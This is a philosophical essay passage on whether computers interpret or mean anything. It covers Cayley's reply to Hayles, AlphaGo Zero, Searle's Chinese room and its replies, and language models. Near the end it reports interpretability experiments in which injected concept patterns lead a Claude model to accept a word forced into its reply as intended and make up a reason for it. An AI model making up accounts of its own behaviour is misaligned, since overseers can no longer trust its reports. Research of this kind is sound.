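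John Cayley rejects this reading in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Codependents* (2026). Cayley writes and programs electronic literature, including *riverIsland*, which Hayles discussed in her original lecture. She replaced it with *Evolution* in the published version. He says he had designed into *riverIsland* everything she credited its program with knowing. He makes the same point about *Taroko Gorge*, a simple poetry generator by Nick Montfort. Hayles says the program knows which kind of word goes where and how fast the text should scroll. Cayley replies that Montfort put this knowledge into the program or found it in the programming language.

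Cayley sees the model in *Evolution* as essentially a fixed table of how often one item follows another in Heldén's writing. He admires its treatment of blank spaces as part of the language but credits its human creators for this. He doubts that readers could notice any effect from the planets and the coffee. He prefers "codependency" to "assemblage" because writers adapt their ideas to what the program can do, and readers have to give the output meaning.

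Heldén's reaction fits either view, since the ideas were new to him but he was the one who recognised them. The best evidence for Hayles is the selection of variants, which Cayley says little about. The program does choose between alternatives by a standard. But it gets no later feedback when it chooses badly, unlike in the shop, where the delivery charge revealed the error. If a reader finds the new line dreadful, the program carries on in the same way. *Evolution* therefore does worse than the shop's bill on Hayles's own condition about error.

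### Is there any accident in a computer?

Cayley also takes a more general argument from Aden Evens. In *The Digital and Its Discontents* (2024), Evens argues that computers exclude contingency because everything in them follows binary rules. Sack (2025), in *Warren Sack reviews The Digital and Its Discontents*, summarizes these rules as leaving "no room for play, openness, accident, or creativity". Cayley concludes that a program's operations are purely formal. They can transform what an author put in, but they add no contingency of their own apart from pseudorandomness, which he does not count as interpretation. Engineers try to prevent accidents from outside, such as those caused by cosmic rays.

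Sack complains that Evens concentrates on bits and largely ignores software. By the same reasoning, one could say that English literature consists only of twenty-six letters. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks simple parts can produce only simple results, but it doesn't show that programs interpret anything.

Sensors are a bigger problem for the argument. Hayles points out that a computer with sensors meets the same kinds of uncertainty that organisms evolved to handle. Nothing in the docking program determined where the sun would be. Evens and Cayley could answer that a camera turns glare into numbers, in a format its designers chose, and loses everything else. But animals' senses are selective too. Hayles cites a well-known study which found that a frog's eye sends the brain highly organised signals, not a copy of the light that falls on it. If such selection doesn't stop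 a frog from interpreting what it sees, it shouldn't by itself stop a machine.

Cayley's point about authorship is much harder to answer. The docking system may encounter an unexpected shadow, but people decided in advance which explanations it could consider.

### Machines that learn

That point is less convincing when applied to AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the rules, a neural network and a method of searching through possible moves, but no human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). It started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days.

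At each position, the network estimated the result on a scale from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win. When the game ended, the training procedure squared the difference between the estimate and the actual result. An estimate of 0.6 for a player who won gave an error of (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If the player lost, the error was (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. Training adjusted the network to reduce these errors and to bring its choice of moves closer to the search's.

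Hayles says AlphaGo Zero played like a beginner after 3 hours, reached an intermediate level after 19, and was superhuman after 70, able to beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. This is close to what Silver and colleagues report. However, after 36 hours the program had already overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and it played the 100–0 match against that version after 72. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for about 40 days, beat the stronger AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

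AlphaGo Zero fits Hayles's account of interpretation better than any of her other examples. The position on the board is the sign, the game's eventual result is the object, and the program's estimate of that result and its move make up the interpretant. The estimate can be wrong, and during training the program's mistakes changed how it played later.

AlphaGo Zero also came to prefer corner sequences that were previously unknown. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say that the program "discovered new knowledge". Its designers cannot have built in moves that they didn't know. Cayley could reply that the moves were already implicit in the rules, but theorems are also implicit in their axioms, and mathematicians still discover them.

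Hayles goes too far in the other direction when she says that such a computer "knows" more than humans because they can't reconstruct everything that happened inside it. Nobody can reconstruct the path of every raindrop in a storm, but that doesn't mean the storm knows anything. The new corner sequences are better evidence of knowledge because they helped the program win.

The designers did build in the aim of winning. AlphaGo Zero could learn how to win, but it could not learn whether winning was worthwhile or come to prefer a beautifully played loss. The designers also decided when it would stop learning. After training ends, the network does not change unless someone trains it again, so an opponent who finds a weakness can keep exploiting it until then.

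## Searle's Chinese room, language models and what a computer's signs are about

AlphaGo Zero's estimate of who will win a game of Go can be right or wrong. A separate question is whether the estimate is about the game for the program itself or only for the people who built it. Hayles accepts that the "cogent objections" to her view concern aboutness, and she takes the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle, as their classic version.

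### A man with a rule book

Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* in response to software by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he didn't, although that isn't stated in the story.

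Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines doing the program's work by hand in Chinese. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. When people outside pass in a story and some questions, he follows the rules and passes back symbols that Chinese speakers take for a native speaker's answers. Yet he doesn't know that the story mentions a hamburger, or even that the symbols tell a story.

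Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in premises:

1. Programs are purely formal. Their rules handle symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Form is not the same thing as content and is not enough to produce it.

Therefore running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

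Searle uses the room to support his third premise, though he also calls that premise a logical truth. Someone looking through the window could take the symbols for chess moves or stock market predictions, and the man would shuffle them exactly as before. The online shop's program had the same problem, since nothing in its calculation made the 5 a sum of money.

Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect, so the fact that a machine converses better than any earlier one can't by itself refute his argument.

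Searle adds a fourth premise, that brains cause minds. For instance, some kinds of thirst occur when a peptide called angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire. Anything else with a mind would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's, and could not get them just by running a program. A computer model of the stomach doesn't digest pizza, and Searle sees no reason why a computer model of thinking should think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a later version in which he says that describing a program necessarily leaves out these biological powers.

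Searle allows that silicon might think and calls the question "up for grabs", though people often take his argument to mean that only living things can think. The weakness of the fourth premise is that he doesn't say which of the brain's powers matter, so nobody could use it to test a particular machine.

### Does the whole room understand?

The most common answer to Searle is the systems reply. On this view, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules, paper and stored symbols does.

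Searle replies that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. But it doesn't follow that the system wouldn't understand, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as a tall man can have a short thumb. The philosopher Ned Block makes a similar point about inferences from part to whole. Bill's company may have sold uranium to North Korea even if Bill never has. *Block's Reply*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reproduces this example.

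In a letter that Daniel Dennett quoted in The New York Review of Books, Searle insisted that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody had said they did, because the claim was about the larger system.

Searle's other reply is better. He says the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and that the dispute is over whether right answers are enough. He adds that one can also describe a stomach as processing information. The systems reply therefore shows that the system might understand, but gives no independent reason to think it does.

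Searle reports an objection to the third premise from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. Someone who waves a bar magnet in a dark room sees no light, and might wrongly conclude that light can't be electromagnetic. Searle answers that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas symbols considered purely as symbols have none. This is true, but a running computer is a physical object. Searle concedes that hardware has causal powers and says only that his opponents can't appeal to them, because they think the program is all that matters.

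Hayles's claim is about actual machines, with sensors, networks and human partners, not programs alone. Searle's argument about programs therefore doesn't directly contradict her conclusion, but she still needs to explain what the rest of the machine contributes.

### The door slot

Hayles endorsed a version of the systems reply in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), where she followed the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins in holding that the whole room knows Chinese. She replied to Searle more fully in a 2009 essay for the National Humanities Center, *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room*, drawing on the philosopher Andy Clark, who argues that a person's thinking can include things outside the head. On this view, everything in the room belongs to one extended cognitive system, and the room knows Chinese "at least in a behavioral sense".

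Hayles held that cognition requires a flow of information, embodied processes that interpret it, and contexts that support this interpretation. By this standard, she counted the basket, the rule book and even the slot in the door as cognizers. The slot receives characters, "interprets" them by letting them through, and creates a context by its shape and position.

Searle wrote in 1980 that people say an automatic door "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell". He explained that tools extend human purposes, so it is natural to describe them in the terms we use for people. He thought nothing about doors followed from this. Abe Geil, commenting on Hayles's essay, objected that she could attribute cognition so widely only by radically reducing what counts as cognition.

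The slot would fail Hayles's 2019 conditions of at least two options and the possibility of error. It lets through whatever fits, and nothing it lets through would be a mistake. It also anticipates nothing and gains nothing. The rule book comes little closer to meeting these conditions, because a misprint in it is a mistake by the people who wrote it. The man is the only part of the room that can clearly misread a symbol, so under her stricter conditions the argument returns to the person Searle started with.

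Another commentator, Geof Winthrop-Young, asked how Hayles's approach differed from the systems reply. Hayles acknowledged in the discussion that Searle had considered a man who memorises the rules. She also described a version of the reply in which a "virtual" mind that understands Chinese runs alongside the man's conscious one, and suggested that the two might develop together. But the rules in Searle's room are fixed, so it is unclear what would develop.

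Her essay differs from the systems reply by attributing cognition to the parts, including the door slot, as well as the whole. It also changes what "know" and "understand" mean. Hayles says she is less interested in whether Searle was right than in how much ideas about the mind have changed since, which makes the essay more a history of assumptions than a refutation.

Hayles also appeals to emergence, the appearance of new properties when simple parts interact. If mindless neurons can produce a mind through feedback loops, she argues, then symbol handling with enough such loops might produce meaning. This is possible, but she doesn't explain how it would happen. Under questioning she agreed that emergence guarantees nothing, and described Karl Sims's installation *Galápagos*, in which a computer displays evolving patterns on twelve screens. The program generates the new patterns, and visitors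 choose which ones become the parents of the next generation by standing in front of those they like.

Hayles makes a more promising remark near the start of the essay. She suggests that a person who spent long enough matching Chinese symbols would begin to notice how they go together, such as which ones behave like nouns and which like verbs, so matching would be a first step towards meaning.

The decipherment of Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Crete and Greece, shows how much people can learn from a script's patterns alone. Alice Kober worked out from them that the words changed their endings. Michael Ventris later guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns, such as Knossos, and found that the language was Greek. The decipherers could learn a great deal of grammar from the patterns, but they needed the town names to connect the script with the world.

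### Waking at five

By 2019 Hayles had a different reply, based on her question about the computer's umwelt: what does the machine have information about?

Hayles compares this to waking up without an alarm clock. She says that when she decides to wake at 5 a.m., she invariably does so within a minute or two. She isn't conscious while she sleeps, so something else in her body must be keeping track of time. She suggests that it could count heartbeats.

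Counting heartbeats would be a poor way to wake at a set time. Someone who fell asleep at 11 p.m. and wanted to wake at 5 a.m. would have to count 21,600 beats, assuming 60 a minute. If the heart slowed to 50, they would wake at 6.12. But Hayles's argument doesn't depend on the mechanism. She argues that a body can contain information that its owner isn't conscious of and that isn't present in every part. She says a computer similarly has information about the time, the number of clock cycles an operation has taken, the layers of its code and the next steps of its algorithms. It may also be able to detect and delete a virus.

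This improves on the door slot, because one can check whether a system contains particular information. It also answers anyone who judges what the whole room knows by what the man knows. However, Searle had already considered whether understanding might be unconscious, and replied that an unconscious part of the man would still have only the rule that one squiggle follows another. The sleeper, by contrast, knew before going to bed what 5 a.m. was and why she wanted to be up.

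Searle could agree with Hayles that computers do not understand as humans do, and could accept everything on her list of what a computer has information about. He would deny only that any of it amounts to meaning. Hayles calls the objection about aboutness cogent, but her reply that computers achieve meaning in a behavioural sense does not address it.

Her defence is that Searle's standard is anthropocentric. He put a human being in the room, so readers look for human understanding and find none. This is a fair criticism of the thought experiment but a less fair one of his theory, since Searle attributes mental states to dogs and monkeys and thinks Martians with quite different brains might have them. But he rejects the idea of meaning without a mind, which Hayles's examples of trees and bacteria depend on. She can use "meaning" more broadly than he does, but that broader sense can't show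 that he was wrong.

### A clock and a hamburger

The clock is a good test of whether information inside a computer can make its symbols refer to anything outside it. Suppose a processor runs at three billion cycles a second. When its counter has gone up by six billion, two seconds have passed. The counter can also be wrong, since a clock that runs one part in a thousand too fast gains 3.6 seconds an hour.

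Searle goes too far when he says that the information in such a system is only "in the eyes of the programmers and the interpreters". An onlooker may treat the counter as a record of chess moves, but it still tracks the seconds and not the moves of any chess game. The connection is physical, like the one between a tree's rings and its age.

But tree rings carry information about age without being about age for the tree. The clock's connection to the world is also very narrow. If a program displays "It is five o'clock" whenever the counter reaches a certain value, there is some reason to connect those words with the time, but the clock does nothing to connect "The hamburger was burnt" with hamburgers. A computer could have perfect information about every cycle it had ever run and still have no connection with hamburgers. Most of what Hayles lists is this kind of internal information.

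Sensors would widen the connection. Searle calls this the robot reply, and he answers it by putting the man inside the robot. The man doesn't know that some of the Chinese symbols now come from a television camera and that others move the robot's legs. Again, his ignorance doesn't settle whether the whole robot understands. Searle's example shows that a camera need not bring understanding, but a symbol could still be more connected with hamburgers than with chess if it reliably appears when a hamburger is in front of the camera and the robot uses it to pick the hamburger up.

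### Language models

When Hayles published her essay in 2019, few people outside the field had used a large language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Inside the Mind of an AI* (2023), she wrote about OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. She thought its grasp of reference was fragile, because it had learnt how words relate to other words without any experience of what they stand for. GPT-3 and its 2023 successor, GPT-4, are now long out of date, but Linear B posed the same problem before anyone recognised the name Knossos in it.

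In 2023, the journal *Critical Inquiry* held an online forum on language models, and Hayles wrote the afterword. The forum returned to *Against Theory* (1982), in which the critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine someone on a beach finding a verse by Wordsworth in the sand. Then a wave leaves the next verse. Knapp and Michaels argue that if no one intended the marks, they only look like words and are not a poem. By that standard, a model's output has no meaning unless some person means something by it.

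But a model writes recognisable English because it learnt from millions of people who meant what they wrote, whereas marks left by a wave would resemble Wordsworth only by an astonishing accident. A model's output also differs from a photocopied letter, which still means what its author intended, because a model can produce a sentence that nobody has ever written or had in mind. The theory of intention was built for authors and accidents, and it doesn't easily fit a model's sentences. Hayles has a further reason to reject the theory, since it would also rule out her example of the tree.

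In *Bacteria to AI* and later writing, Hayles holds that models simulate natural language and have an umwelt that partly overlaps with the human one. The text a model produces is real text, which people can read, believe and act on, so if anything is only simulated, it is a speaker who means what the text says. This differs from Searle's example of a computer simulation of digestion, which cannot digest a real pizza.

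Hayles (2025) also supports the idea of overlap in *My First Book and Where It Led*, which says that the laws science discovers are "never about nature as such but about our experience of nature". If humans also know the world only through their own umwelt, a model's limited access to it is less of a special case. Still, a person who is told that a stove is cold can touch it to check, while a model that has learnt only from text depends on other people's reports of touching stoves. Models that also take in images or operate machines have more direct access, although Searle would treat them as further examples of the robot reply.

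Cayley doubts that a language model can have an umwelt. He asks how an inert process with no definite body could have one. A model does nothing until someone starts it, and after training it is a snapshot, for which no time passes. He also points out that models work with tokens, often fragments of words, so the words a reader sees on the screen were never really in the model.

The point about tokens is weak, because speech consists of sounds that are not words either. Inertness isn't decisive by itself. Uexküll reported that ticks at an institute in Rostock had survived eighteen years without food, waiting for a signal that never came, and he did not conclude that they had no umwelt. But the ticks were alive throughout and would eventually have starved. Cayley's objection is most convincing if it means that nothing can go well or badly for a model while it is inert. Davin Heckman had made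 a similar point in the 2009 National Humanities Center discussion, arguing that for a machine to have a mind like a person's, its intelligence would have to be relevant to the machine "from its own perspective".

Searle's argument also covers neural networks. In 1990 he replaced the room with a gym full of men who speak only English, each doing the job of one or more nodes in a network. Together the men produce correct answers in Chinese, which none of them understands. The argument still applies if a model learnt its own rules.

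Findings from inside the models are more relevant than how well they talk. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether the company's Claude models could report on their own internal states. He recorded the pattern of activity that went with a particular concept, such as text in capital letters, then added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In successful trials, it reported the injection before it had written anything that could have given the concept away.

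In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it.

This is the kind of evidence needed to answer Hayles's 2019 question. It indicates that a model can contain information about its own states and that this information can affect what the model reports, though unreliably. It also counts against Searle's claim that an onlooker can interpret the symbols in any way, since the pattern for "bread" affected answers about bread. But the men in the gym could carry out every step of the same experiment without any of them needing to think of bread.
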